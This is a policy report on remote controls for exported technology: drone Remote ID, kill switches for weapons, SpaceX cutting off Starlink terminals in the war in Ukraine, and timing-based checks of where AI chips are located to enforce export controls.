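DJI also argued that Remote ID now made enforcement easier. Commercial UAV News disagreed, citing the technical limits of some Remote ID equipment and likely low compliance among owners of older drones. Even a perfect signal would help only if someone received it and then looked up the owner or reached the operator in time.

### Police access and fines

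When GAO reviewed the system in 2024, most of that chain was missing. Local police forces knew little about Remote ID and had received no guidance on it. An officer who had a drone's serial number had to ask one of 25 FAA agents nationwide for the owner's details. The agents typically answered within 48 hours, by which time the drone would have landed and the operator left. All seven police agencies that GAO interviewed said this would significantly delay their response. GAO's interviewees were not a representative sample, but every force relied on the same 25 agents and faced the same 48-hour wait.

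The weakness became public later that year, when people across New Jersey reported seeing mysterious drones. The FAA told Fox News that it was still working on giving police access to its registration data.

By January 2026 the FAA had built a system that lets authorised users retrieve registrations and flight permissions. The Department of Homeland Security can connect to it, but the Justice Department, which includes the FBI, chose not to take part. In March the FAA showed police at a conference how to use an app that displays registration data for drones flying nearby. GAO considers the FAA's work on guidance and the database connection complete. It still lists as unfinished a separate Homeland Security app, which that department had expected to complete by August 2025.

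The FAA (2026) announced fines of $1,771 to $36,770 for 18 drone flights between 2023 and 2025, and action against the licences of eight pilots. The largest fine was for flying near emergency aircraft at a wildfire in April 2023. The agency's 2026 policy requires legal action when a drone endangers the public, enters restricted airspace illegally or helps someone commit another crime. In April it started a programme to act faster after finding a violation (AVweb, *FAA Launches Faster Drone Enforcement Program*).

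The FAA's announcement does not mention Remote ID, so it is not evidence that the broadcasts helped catch anyone. Witnesses, video or a crashed drone could have led to the same fines. Eighteen is also a small number given FAA forecasts, quoted by GAO, of more than a million commercial drones and about 1.9 million recreational ones in the country in 2025.

Fines also do not show how many operators comply. A better test would be to detect drones with radar or cameras at a sample of places and count how many are broadcasting. Investigators could then examine some of them on the ground to check that their serial numbers are genuine.

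### Careless operators, criminals and home builders

Remote ID is best suited to careless operators. Someone who flies a new drone over a stadium without checking the rules has probably left the broadcast on and registered under a real name. An officer can use a phone to find the operator and ask them to land. A geofence would have worked better in this case, since it could have prevented the flight without an officer.

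A criminal who buys an ordinary drone may also leave the broadcast on, through ignorance or haste. The operator's position is then more useful than the register, because police can go there even if the drone is unregistered or the name is false. But a criminal who plans ahead can disable the broadcast, send false information or leave before anyone arrives. A fine of up to $75,000 will not deter someone who already risks a long prison sentence.

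Someone who builds a drone from parts can avoid Remote ID altogether by ignoring the duty to add a module that broadcasts a serial number. The builder can also leave out geofencing. Remote ID can then help only because a drone that broadcasts no ID looks suspicious, much as a missing medallion exposes an illegal taxi. Justice Department officials told GAO that the system might help the FBI separate registered drones from unregistered ones that could have a criminal purpose.

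A drone that doesn't broadcast its identity is more suspicious when fewer harmless drones are silent too. Suppose 10,000 drones fly over a city in a month, and ten of them are on criminal missions without broadcasting. If 5 per cent of the others are also silent, there will be about 500 harmless silent drones, and only about one silent drone in 50 will be on a criminal mission. If 0.5 per cent of the others are silent, about one in six will be. Better compliance by law-abiding owners therefore makes Remote ID more useful against people who ignore it, while the exemption for light drones makes it less useful.

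Police also need radar, cameras or other sensors to notice a drone that isn't broadcasting, and a way to stop it. Since July 2026, a federal rule has let trained state and local officers detect, track, disable or seize drones that pose a credible threat to places such as prisons, critical infrastructure and major public events, according to Mondaq's *Latest FCC, DOJ, DHS Actions On Drones Indicate An Increased Focus* (2026). Newsweek's *Trump administration expands federal effort to combat drone threats* (2026) reports that in November the US government set up a joint process for its agencies to assess and deploy counter-drone equipment without endangering other aircraft. A working broadcast can help these officers decide which drones to leave alone, if they can check that it is genuine.

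## Disabling exported weapons and Starlink terminals at a distance

Remote ID can show police where a drone's operator is standing, but it cannot ground the drone. A permissive action link, a coded lock inside an American nuclear weapon, does control use, because a crew cannot arm the weapon without the code.

The United States introduced these locks because it had stationed nuclear weapons with its allies. In 1960 members of Congress toured NATO bases in Europe and found that only a few American guards stood between allied crews and American bombs. A pilot or a rebellious officer might have used one without the American president's approval. In June 1962 President John F. Kennedy ordered permissive links for NATO's nuclear weapons. Allied forces could then keep the weapons close at hand but needed codes held by the United States to use them.

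The lock prevents someone without the code from setting off an intact weapon. A thief could still steal the weapon and take it apart for its nuclear material. The lock also does not restrain a government that has the code. A state with enough time and skill might rebuild the weapon without the lock, so the lock mainly provides time to recover a stolen weapon.

### A kill switch for captured tanks

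In June 2014 the insurgent group ISIS captured the Iraqi city of Mosul, along with American equipment belonging to three Iraqi army divisions, including Humvees, helicopters, anti-aircraft guns and M1 Abrams tanks. ISIS paraded the weapons and then used them to take the Mosul Dam from Kurdish forces, and American aircraft later bombed American-made vehicles. Jonathan Zittrain, who directed Harvard's Berkman Center for Internet and Society, responded in Scientific American with *The Case for Kill Switches in Military Weaponry*, which proposed building heavy weapons so that somebody could disable them remotely.

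Zittrain's model for the kill switch was the smartphone. Thefts of iPhones had fallen sharply after Apple gave owners a way to disable a lost phone. A kill switch leaves a weapon usable until somebody sends a signal to disable it, unlike a permissive action link, which keeps the weapon locked until somebody enters a code. Zittrain also described an intermediate option, an expiry date after which the weapon would stop working unless a satellite had sent it a coded renewal. A digital signature would let the weapon check that the renewal was genuine.

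If Iraq's tanks had needed a new licence every 30 days, every tank captured when ISIS took Mosul in June would have stopped working before ISIS took the dam in August, unless ISIS had removed the lock. With one-year licences and renewal dates spread evenly over the year, only about one in six would have stopped by then.

Zittrain considered three possible holders of the switch. The simplest choice was the country that received the weapons, so that Iraq's government could have disabled the tanks it lost. The supplier could instead keep the switch, which would turn weapons from a product into a service. The third option was the United Nations Security Council, where a veto would usually block the switch's use, though members might agree to use it against a group such as ISIS, which was already under an arms embargo.

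### Hacking, removal and trust

An enemy might trigger the switch during a battle. Armies already worry about much simpler locks. Tanks, for example, start without keys because crews can lose them in combat. In an interview for Popular Science's *Should Tanks Be More Like iPhones?*, Zittrain replied that an expiry date would limit the damage, because a hacker who broke the system could let a weapon run past its date but could not stop it early.

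That reply deals with forged messages but not with jamming. If the enemy blocked the renewal signal until the licences expired, the weapons would stop working. A longer licence would give the owner more time to get around the jamming, but it would also give a thief more time to use a stolen weapon.

Someone who has the weapon and a workshop may be able to remove the lock. Zittrain accepted that no safeguard is foolproof and that hackers often regard physical possession as "game over", but he thought the useful question was how much time and effort removal would take. Some weapons already depend on batteries that run out or on maintenance that a thief cannot provide. His argument is reasonable for ISIS, which used its captured weapons within weeks, but weaker for a state, which could spend years studying one captured tank and then apply the results to the rest.

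Buyers may also refuse a weapon that its supplier can disable. Zittrain answered that buyers cannot be sure today's weapons contain no secret switch, and that openly stated terms would at least tell them what they were accepting. But a buyer who knows about the switch still has to guess whether the supplier would use it during a war the supplier disapproved of. Zittrain expected many buyers to go elsewhere, though the United States might be the only country willing to sell to some of them.

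He also acknowledged that governments that trusted the switch might supply more weapons, including to rebel groups, and that the world would be worse off if the switch then proved easy to remove. He saw little use for the switch in small arms because so many are already in circulation.

### Few tools for weapons in use

An exported object is diverted when it reaches a place or user that its licence does not allow. *Technologies to counter the diversion of small arms and light weapons* (Grand-Clément and Cops, 2023), a paper for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) and the Flemish Peace Institute, lists 13 technologies that might help prevent diversion. None is a remote kill switch. The closest are the radio chips and fingerprint readers in "smart guns", which let only an approved user fire. Most of the others would help officials mark, count or track weapons.

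Grand-Clément and Cops looked mainly at technologies that companies already use in their supply chains, so their list does not show that a kill switch is impractical. Governments had made little use of even simpler tools, partly because the countries that receive weapons worry about who could read the data or get into the software. Soldiers also have reason to object to radio tags, since an enemy might detect the tags on the battlefield. Some governments divert weapons themselves and would not want that to be easier to detect.

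The review found fewer tools for weapons in active use than for weapons in transit. The Iraqi army's tanks, for example, were already in use, so a sealed container or a customs check could no longer have helped.

### How Russian forces obtained Starlink

In February 2026 the American company SpaceX cut off thousands of Starlink terminals that Russian forces were using in Ukraine. Starlink is SpaceX's satellite internet service. Each terminal is a dish that connects to one of more than 11,000 satellites in low orbit, so it works where an army has destroyed the telephone network.

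Ukraine had made it easy to bring terminals into the country. Militarnyi's *Starlink on Russian Drones* explains that the government simplified its telecommunications rules as far as possible in 2022 to get the service running quickly. The Insider's *No connection* reports that by early 2026 Ukraine had about 200,000 terminals, only half of which had come through official channels.

SpaceX did not sell Starlink in Russia. Russian buyers imported terminals through other countries and registered them to front men, as the Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes. Nordsint (2026) traced some of the purchases through import paperwork. SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, described another route, telling The Economist that people ordered terminals through Ukraine and smuggled them to Russian troops in the east, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Маск розповів, як Росія отримала Starlink для використання у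 війні проти України*.

SpaceX already blocked service inside Russia, but Euromaidan Press (2026) reports that a terminal began working as it approached the Ukrainian border. Location alone could not distinguish Russian terminals from Ukrainian ones at the front, where soldiers on both sides were using the same model of dish a few kilometres apart.

Late in 2025, Russian units began putting Starlink terminals on drones, including the Molniya, a cheap aircraft made partly of plywood and foam, with an average range of about 30 kilometres. With Starlink, operators could watch live video and steer the Molniya to targets up to 100 kilometres away, and ordinary jamming had little effect, according to *Russia's Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* (2026) by the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American think tank. ISW recorded strikes in January on trucks,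 fuel tankers and a bus along one of Ukraine's main supply roads.

On 27 January Russian drones hit a passenger train in the Kharkiv region, killing at least five people. The strike became the formal reason for Ukraine's campaign against Russian use of Starlink, although Starlink may not have guided the drones. The Ukrainian drone expert Serhiy Beskrestnov thought they had more likely relayed signals from one drone to another.

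### The speed limit and the whitelist

SpaceX began with a speed limit, which Ukraine had introduced as an emergency measure by 31 January. The Insider puts the limit at 90 km/h, and Trench Art (2026) puts it at 75 km/h. According to TechRadar's *Ukraine launches even more Starlink drones despite a 100mph limit* (2026), a terminal restarted if it exceeded the limit for two minutes. A drone flying at 150 km/h would cover 5 kilometres before losing its connection.

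A speed limit on Starlink terminals affects drones regardless of who is flying them. Trench Art reports that the limit grounded thousands of satellite-guided drones on both sides until SpaceX exempted the terminals on a list that Ukraine supplied. Meduza's *How Ukraine's military uses Starlink* (2026) says instead that Ukrainian terminals kept working because they had access to Starshield, SpaceX's military service. Both accounts may be partly right, since The Insider counted only a few thousand Ukrainian terminals on Starshield.

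A whitelist is a list of registered devices allowed to operate; all others are blocked. Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced one for Starlink on 2 February. Soldiers registered their terminals through DELTA, the army's battlefield management system. Civilians had to visit a public service centre, where registration was free according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Begins Tracking Starlink Terminals to Disable Those Used by Russian Forces*. Companies were to register through an online service.

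On 5 February SpaceX cut off terminals that were not registered in Ukraine, according to OSW (2026), a Polish research institute. The first batch of registered terminals was working by then, but Ukraine updated the list only once a day. Ukrinform's *Verified Starlink terminals operational as Russian access blocked* reports that Fedorov asked people whose terminals were still offline to wait and said officials were working on real-time updates.

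Some lawful users therefore lost their connection as well, and Musk later acknowledged that they included many ordinary people who used Starlink for work or study. He gave no number, so their loss cannot be compared with the military benefit.

### What changed at the front

Ukrainian and Russian officials gave opposite accounts of the effect. Euromaidan Press' *Russia used Starlink in strike drones that reached Kyiv* describes a "massive collapse" of Russian front-line command. A source in Ukraine's General Staff said only that worse communications had led to fewer attacks in some areas, according to bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine says Russian frontline activity drops after Starlink terminals blocked* (2026). Russia's deputy defence minister, Alexei Krivoruchko, denied any effect on the intensity or effectiveness of drone units. The head of military communications, Valery Tishkov, said that only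 individual units had used Starlink, mainly to mislead the enemy.

The behaviour of Russian troops contradicts Tishkov. Pro-war Russian bloggers complained that command posts had lost their video feeds, and one wrote that control over parts of the front had returned to its 2022 level. Volunteers raised money for replacement equipment. Ukrainian soldiers told the BBC that their opponents had switched to radios and cables, which one soldier said made Russian actions easier to understand (BBC's *Musk cuts Starlink access for Russian forces*).

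The number of Russian attacks is less convincing evidence. Ukraine's General Staff counted 338 clashes on 1 February and no more than 200 on any day from 2 to 8 February. But the daily average for January and February was about 180, so 1 February was unusually violent and the numbers then returned to normal. The fall also began three days before SpaceX cut off the unregistered terminals. The earlier speed limit would have affected drones but not a stationary dish in a trench.

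The news agency AFP calculated from ISW's maps that Ukrainian forces then retook 201 square kilometres between 11 and 15 February, their fastest advance since the summer of 2023. According to BSS's *Ukraine made fastest battlefield gain in 2.5 years last week* (2026), Russia had controlled 72 of these and had only claimed to control the other 129. The Insider cites a lower estimate of 49 square kilometres on part of the southern front.

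The dates of territorial gains are also uncertain. Ukrinform's *Ukraine regains more ground than it loses in February* explains that ISW keeps an area marked as Russian until enough public evidence shows that the Russians have left. Land can therefore appear to change hands long after it did. A Ukrainian soldier quoted by Gwara Media (2026) laughed at reports of newly liberated settlements near Dobropillia, which he said Ukraine had held for two months. The gains AFP reported were mostly on another part of the front, but the same delay could affect them.

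ISW thought the Ukrainian attacks were "likely leveraging" the Starlink block. RBC-Ukraine reported that a NATO official attributed part of their success to the block. It also mentioned Russian complaints about the Russian government's own restrictions on the messaging service Telegram. Ukraine had also moved large forces to the area before attacking. Elsewhere, Russian troops kept advancing without Starlink, and OSW recorded Russian gains in Kostiantynivka and Kupiansk.

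Longer records do not isolate the effect of the Starlink ban either. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Moscow's territorial gains falter as world marks fourth anniversary of Russia's invasion* (2026) reports that Russia gained 90 square kilometres in a week at the end of January, then 53, 28 and 21 in the following three weeks. But NV's *Ukraine pushes Russian forces back, no defense collapse on front predicted* (2026) reports that weekly figures from the Institute for the Study of War (ISW) had been fluctuating widely since November. In April Russia lost more ground than it gained. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *ISW* (2026) reports that the institute listed the ban as one of several possible causes of a slowdown that had started months earlier.

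The evidence is much stronger for drones steered over Starlink, because they cannot work without the connection, while an army may have many reasons to attack less often. Rubikon, the Russian drone unit behind many of the January strikes, stopped publishing videos of attacks deep behind Ukrainian lines, according to The Insider. ISW noted that the unit still posted about strikes but no longer gave detailed locations. Ukrainian soldiers said the Molniya drones attacking supplies in the Dnipropetrovsk region had disappeared.

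### False registrations and slower substitutes

Russian forces tried to get back onto the network by having Ukrainians register terminals for them. They paid some residents to do it, and Ukraine's prisoner-of-war agency said people in Russia were blackmailing the families of captured soldiers. SpaceX would see a genuine terminal with a valid registration, so nobody had to counterfeit anything. One Russian channel claimed to know of 200 successes. Even if this is true, 200 terminals would replace only a small part of what Russia had lost.

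Ukrainian hackers exploited the demand by setting up fake registration services on Telegram. They collected the locations of nearly 2,500 Russian terminals and almost $6,000 in fees, and identified 31 Ukrainians willing to register terminals for Russia. Ukraine's defence ministry confirmed the operation.

The available substitutes were worse than Starlink. Russia's Yamal satellites orbit much higher, so signals take longer to arrive, and the ground dishes are large enough to reveal a command post. Soldiers complained that wind could knock a dish out of alignment and that the connection was barely good enough to send a message. Field telephones and fibre-optic cables worked but took more effort to install.

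Russia could still carry out long-range strikes by linking its larger Shahed drones in a mesh network, in which each drone passes signals to the next. ISW expected these attacks to continue, though with less precision against moving targets, because Russia would have to fly many specially equipped drones at once. A Ukrainian military spokesman reported fewer strikes by small drones in the Zaporizhzhia area after the cut-off, but more by glide bombs.

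In February a Ukrainian commander predicted that Russia would need about six months to find an alternative to Starlink, and ISW thought it would take at least that long. Russia plans to use Rassvet, its own network of low-orbit satellites. Ukraine has named 49 companies that are building it, according to *Russia is building Starlink no foreign company can switch off* (Katola, 2026). In December, ten months after the cut-off, TechRadar reported that Rassvet was losing satellites faster than Russia could build them.

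Russia has also tried to disrupt Ukraine's Starlink service. Interfax-Ukraine's *Russia using electronic warfare against Starlink satellite communications* describes a jammer, mounted on six trailers, that directs powerful interference at passing satellites and disrupts service across an area of up to 20 square kilometres. Beskrestnov said such jamming resumed in 2026 after Ukraine started hitting Russian supply lines with medium-range drones.

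### Why a terminal is easier to disable than a tank

Soldiers who capture an Abrams tank need fuel, ammunition and eventually spare parts, but they can drive it without the manufacturer's permission. A Starlink terminal, by contrast, is useless without a connection to one of SpaceX's satellites. A Russian engineer could take the terminal apart and rewrite its software, but would still need SpaceX's network to carry the signal.

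This largely removes the objection that someone who has a device for long enough will break its lock. SpaceX controlled access from its own equipment, so it could cut off terminals it had sold years earlier without recovering or altering them. It only needed to distinguish permitted terminals from the rest, which it did with the whitelist.

An arms maker could make a tank similarly dependent by fitting a lock that disables it after an expiry date unless it receives a renewal signal. But the tank wouldn't otherwise need the signal, so a thief who removed the lock would have a working tank. Proposed AI chips with expiring licences have the same problem. Zittrain pointed out that some weapons, such as drones flown from a distant base, already rely on outside communications. Adding remote permission controls to these weapons would be a smaller change.

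A provider's control also lasts only while users have no good substitute. Some Russian drones trail a fibre-optic cable back to the operator, so no satellite company can disconnect them. Russia lost one way of controlling drones and sending video, but it kept the explosives, the aircraft and the trained crews.

### Ukraine's own drones lose their connection

On the night of 13–14 October 2026, Ukrainian drones using Starshield began losing their connection above about 160 km/h. Meduza reports that the threshold fell to between 60 and 80 km/h the next day and then rose again. The drones could stay connected at full speed again on 24 October. In CBS News' *Ukraine says it regained full use of Starlink*, the defence minister, Yevhenii Khmara, said connections were stable above 250 mph (about 400 km/h).

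On 12 November, President Volodymyr Zelensky said the limits were back. Later that month, two Ukrainian military sources said in the Kyiv Independent's *Starshield speed restrictions apply only to Russian-occupied territories* that the cap now applied only over Russian-occupied land. They reported very heavy drone losses on some missions and said commanders had cancelled others. Ukraine already could not use the service over Russia itself, according to UNN's *SpaceX restricted Ukraine's access to satellite communications at the borders* (2026).

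Soldiers with stationary terminals barely noticed the speed cap. It mainly affected medium-range attack drones, many of which fly at about twice the permitted speed, and interceptors that chase Russia's jet-powered Shaheds. The Ukrainian air force had reported shooting down about 80 per cent of attacking drones in early October, before operators of the newest interceptors had to return to older radio links. No later figure shows how far the rate fell.

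It is unclear who ordered the restriction. *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (Banco and Slattery, 2026), a Reuters report, attributes the order to the White House, while CBS News reported that SpaceX's chief executive was responsible. The table lists these and other accounts, most of them collected by TechRadar.

| Source of the account | Who imposed the limit |
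|---|---|
| Elon Musk | The US military, and ultimately the president |
| Marco Rubio, US secretary of state | Musk decides, under a private contract |
| Pete Hegseth, US defence secretary | Not the Pentagon |
| President Donald Trump | Not Trump, and probably not Musk |
| SpaceX | Nobody; it blamed a technical problem |
| Reuters | Somebody in the White House |
| Wall Street Journal and CBS News | Musk |

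If the Kyiv Independent's sources are right, the limit stopped at the line of Russian occupation, which is hard to reconcile with SpaceX's explanation. A technical fault would be unlikely to follow a military boundary, which suggests that someone set the limit deliberately but does not show who. Starshield also relies on Starlink's satellites, so Ukrainian soldiers cannot tell from a dropped connection whether the company or the government ordered it.

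Musk had also accused Ukraine of breaking Starlink's terms by using the civilian service for lethal attacks, and said that SpaceX had closed this "loophole", according to Cook's *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits* (2026). The dispute came while Washington was pressing Ukraine to stop attacking Russian oil refineries, but any connection between the two is unclear, according to The Indian Express' *How Starlink, Starshield pause exposed Ukraine's drone warfare vulnerability* (2026).

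On 2 December Ukraine's foreign minister said speed limits remained. Rubio said he had checked the system the previous evening and it was working, according to UA.News' *Sybiga poinformował o ograniczeniu prędkości sieci Starlink na Ukrainie*. Both statements could be true, since a system can work for a soldier in a trench and still disconnect a fast drone.

### Depending on one supplier

Ukraine had asked SpaceX for the February whitelist, and Ukrainian officials decided which terminals to register. Registration only protected users from being mistaken for Russians, not from SpaceX or the US government changing the rules for everyone on the list.

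According to The Insider, Musk had already ordered Starlink shut down during Ukraine's 2022 offensive in the Kherson region, reportedly because he feared a Russian nuclear response. Zittrain had argued that a buyer could accept a kill switch if the supplier stated the terms in advance. But the new limit came without warning in October 2026, and Ukraine could not find out whom to ask to lift it.

Replacing Starlink will be slow. The European Union does not expect its own satellite network, IRIS², before 2029, and Kaja Kallas, who heads its foreign policy, has admitted that Europe has no quick substitute, according to TechRadar. Ukrainian forces used an Israeli service, HiSKY, for an attack in November on a bridge between Russia and Crimea. HiSKY works over Russia but needs specialist operators, so Ukraine will probably keep it for its most valuable missions.

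Drone makers are adapting in the meantime. On 1 December the Ukrainian company Ptashka Drones presented a satellite-controlled attack drone with a top speed of 140 km/h, just below the limit. It would still stop working if the limit fell to 80 km/h again, as it did for a day in October. Another manufacturer, Wild Hornets, says its ground-launched interceptors are unaffected because their terminals stay still, but it is reconsidering an air-launched version that would need a terminal moving at high speed.

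## Checking where an AI chip is by timing its replies

Unlike a Starlink terminal, an AI chip works without any contact with its maker. AI chips are processors that train and run AI models by carrying out enormous numbers of simple calculations at once. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), and the American company Nvidia is the best-known designer. Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China and some other countries, but a chip sold lawfully in Malaysia may end up in a Chinese data centre. Tavenner explains in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026) that a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches the user, and that each sale is an opportunity for smugglers. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the controls. In AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*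 (2025), Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, said the bureau had no reliable way to know where chips went after the first export.

Ping-based location verification would give officials some information about where a chip is. A landmark server, a trusted computer at a known place, sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves the chip is nearby. The proposed Chip Security Act would require location checks on advanced chips.

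### One check, step by step

The method relies on a secret key inside the chip. Nvidia's recent data centre GPUs use such keys for attestation, in which a chip signs a message to prove its identity or its state. Each chip has its own key, and whoever runs the check holds the matching public key. A check has five steps:

1. The landmark server generates a new random number, sends it to the chip and starts a clock.
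2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends back the signature.
3. The server stops the clock when the signature arrives.
4. The server checks the signature with the public key. A match shows that somebody used this chip's key to answer this particular challenge.
5. The server calculates how far a signal could have travelled in half the measured time. The chip cannot be farther away than that.

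Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. The signal has to go out and back, so the chip can be at most about 150 kilometres away for each millisecond of round-trip time.

Suppose a server in Singapore receives a valid reply after 12 milliseconds. The chip must then be within 12 × 150 = 1,800 kilometres of the server. Shenzhen, a centre of China's electronics industry, is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would need at least 17 milliseconds. The fast reply rules out Shenzhen and the rest of mainland China.

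A reply after 30 milliseconds shows only that the chip is within 4,500 kilometres of the server. The chip could be in Shenzhen, or it could be in Singapore on a slow network. A second server may rule out Shenzhen. If one in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply in 8 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,200 kilometres of that city, and Shenzhen is about 2,500 kilometres away. One such reply is enough, however slowly the chip answers other servers.

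The calculation can use a lower speed, because light in glass fibre travels at only about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, use this speed to calculate the radius r of the circle around a server:

r = ½ × t × ⅔ × c,

where t is the round-trip time and c is the speed of light. The 12-millisecond reply then puts the chip within 1,200 kilometres instead of 1,800. But the smaller circle is only valid if the signal travelled through fibre all the way. Radio signals in air travel at almost the full speed of light, so a cheat with a private chain of radio links could answer from outside the circle. A regulator that wants proof has to use the larger one.

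*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes a related trick with "dark fibre", which is spare cable that a cheat could use privately. Messages on it avoid the congestion and detours of the public internet, so replies arrive sooner. A system that estimates distance from typical internet speeds would therefore underestimate how far away the chip is, but one that relies only on the speed of light would not.

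### Why delay only makes a chip look farther away

To pass the check, a smuggler with a chip in Shenzhen would need the chip's reply to reach the Singapore server within 12 milliseconds. The chip can't send its reply early, because it can't sign a random number before the number arrives. The smuggler could easily delay the reply, but that would make the chip look even farther away.

The smuggler could put another computer in Singapore to answer for the chip. But this computer does not have the chip's key, so it would have to forward the challenge to Shenzhen and wait for the signature, which takes at least 17 milliseconds. The timing check therefore works only if the key stays secret and inside the chip.

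A satellite navigation receiver lacks this protection because it works out its position from signals that anyone can imitate. IAPS estimated that faking GPS signals can cost as little as $200. GPS receivers are also unreliable inside data centres and bunkers.

The time a chip takes to sign its reply makes it seem farther away. If signing takes 10 milliseconds, a chip in the same room as the server will appear to be up to 1,500 kilometres away. The regulator could subtract those 10 milliseconds from every reading, but a cheat who found a way to sign faster could then make a chip seem closer than it is.

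The time a chip takes to sign its reply matters a great deal near a border, but hardly at all in Singapore, which is far from China. Hanoi is roughly 130 kilometres from Chinese territory, so only a reply within about 0.9 milliseconds would prove that a chip there was not in China. If signing takes longer than that, even a landmark server in the same building cannot prove by the speed of light alone that the chip is outside China.

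### How precise the method is

For export control, a regulator needs to know whether a chip is outside a restricted country, not which building it is in. IAPS distinguished this from the broader task of locating a chip anywhere in the world. It considered the narrower task practical enough to attempt soon, and illustrated it with real network timings for Japan and China.

Estimates of precision vary with the number of servers and the quality of the network. IAPS gave a range of 10 to 1,000 kilometres. A technical proposal of the same name, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, which draws on interviews with seven academics, gives a median error of under 100 kilometres. The best precision to expect is about 20 miles (32 kilometres), according to a 2026 study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), cited in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification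 for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Even at that precision, the method cannot reliably distinguish neighbouring data centres.

Alpay and Alpay show that timing locates a machine poorly when no server is nearby. They rented GPUs from cloud companies and timed messages between these machines and computers at known places, called landmarks. For a machine in Bulgaria, none of the 30 landmarks was close, and the best timing showed only that the machine was within 3,168 kilometres of one of them. The measurements ruled out Mumbai and New York but could not rule out Reykjavik, more than 3,500 kilometres from the machine's stated site in Sofia.

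They did better with RIPE Atlas, a worldwide network of small measuring devices. For an Nvidia B200 chip, 169 of these devices returned timings. The nearest recorded a round trip of 0.79 milliseconds, which at fibre speed means the chip was at most 79 kilometres away. Combining the limits from all the devices placed the chip within 44 kilometres of the data centre the cloud company had named. For an older V100 chip, which had no device so close, the figure was 270 kilometres.

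One of the 169 devices reported a reply in less than a millisecond although its registered position was far away. This is physically impossible, so the registered position must have been wrong, and Alpay and Alpay excluded the device. In an enforcement system, an error like this could clear a smuggled chip. If a landmark server registered in Malaysia were really in China, it would receive fast replies from chips in Chinese data centres, and the system would wrongly place those chips in Malaysia.

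These experiments also used machines whose owners had no reason to interfere. Both RIPE Atlas tests ruled out all 11 false locations. The measurements for the Bulgarian machine ruled out nine of 11, all of them thousands of kilometres away. A harder test would be to distinguish Hanoi from Nanning, a Chinese city about 300 kilometres away, while the chip's owner tried to prevent it.

*Semiconductor Engineering's Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* (2026) mentions an alternative in which neighbouring systems confirm each other's location, so that fewer machines might need to contact a landmark server. But if a whole rack of servers were moved to another country, the servers would still detect each other nearby, so someone outside the rack would still have to time the replies of at least one of them.

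### Pings, inspections and the cost of each

Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen carried out the CSET study, and Feldgoise explained the results to Tavenner. The study compared five types of methods: physical inspections, mail inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools, and geolocation. Geolocation includes GPS, pings and topology-based methods, which estimate a chip's location from the networks it connects to.

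They required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and pings met all four. Every other method fell short on security. For example, the owner of a data centre could stage a video inspection or use AI to generate the pictures (Avellar, 2026, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*). Some of these methods were also hard to verify or inaccurate.

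A network connection reveals little about where a chip is. In October 2026, the Israeli security firm Lava found 32 of Nvidia's B300 chips on the network of China Telecom, a state-owned company, because a monitoring program on the servers was open to outsiders. According to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*, Lava could not tell where the chips physically were.

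The CSET researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios to estimate how many diverted chips each method would find per dollar. Physical inspections did not find more per dollar than pings in any scenario. One likely reason is that an inspector has to travel to each data centre and count the chips, while a server can challenge every connected chip each day at little extra cost.

That strongly supports trying pings before the other method, but it does not show that pings would catch most smuggled chips. A simulation can cover a wide range of assumptions about how smugglers will react, but it cannot show which are right. Feldgoise said nobody can know how much smuggling the extra trouble and expense would deter.

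IAPS estimated in 2024 that a system using only software would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Avellar reports that the Trump administration requested $450 million for BIS for the 2027 fiscal year alone. Even if the estimate is several times too low, the system would cost little compared with the bureau's budget. Investigating the chips that fail the check would cost more because people have to do it.

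The low estimate assumes that existing chips need no new parts. AI Frontiers reports that updating the chip's firmware, the basic software that controls it, would be enough. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* (2025) mentions a demonstration of the method on Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. That supports the claim that existing hardware is sufficient, but a demonstration on a chip whose owner cooperates doesn't test how well the method resists a smuggler.

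Feldgoise and colleagues recommend that BIS initially let companies choose any method that meets the four criteria, with inspections as a follow-up to pings. Avellar suggests using delay checks to spot anomalies, then sending an inspector or asking for a video tour. BIS has few inspectors, so this would save their visits for the sites that look most suspicious.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already has software that could estimate a chip's location, partly from network delays, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* (2026). Nvidia announced the software in December 2025 as an optional service that would let data centre operators monitor the temperature, power use and faults of their GPUs. Customers would install it themselves, and it could read data from the chips but not change their settings. Nvidia also said that its GPUs contained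 no tracking hardware or kill switches.

The service became generally available in May 2026 as Fleet Intelligence. A small program on the customer's server collects measurements of each GPU's firmware and configuration, signed with credentials stored on the chip. Nvidia's attestation service compares the measurements with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail. Nvidia runs these checks for free, daily or when the customer asks. A pass shows that the GPU is genuine and that nobody has altered its configuration. The checks do not measure distance, so they complement a ping but do not replace it.

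Attestation in Fleet Intelligence works only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations of chips. Customers can monitor the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, but without the signed check. Hopper's hardware may not be the obstacle, since those chips also have Nvidia's confidential computing features, which supply the keys.

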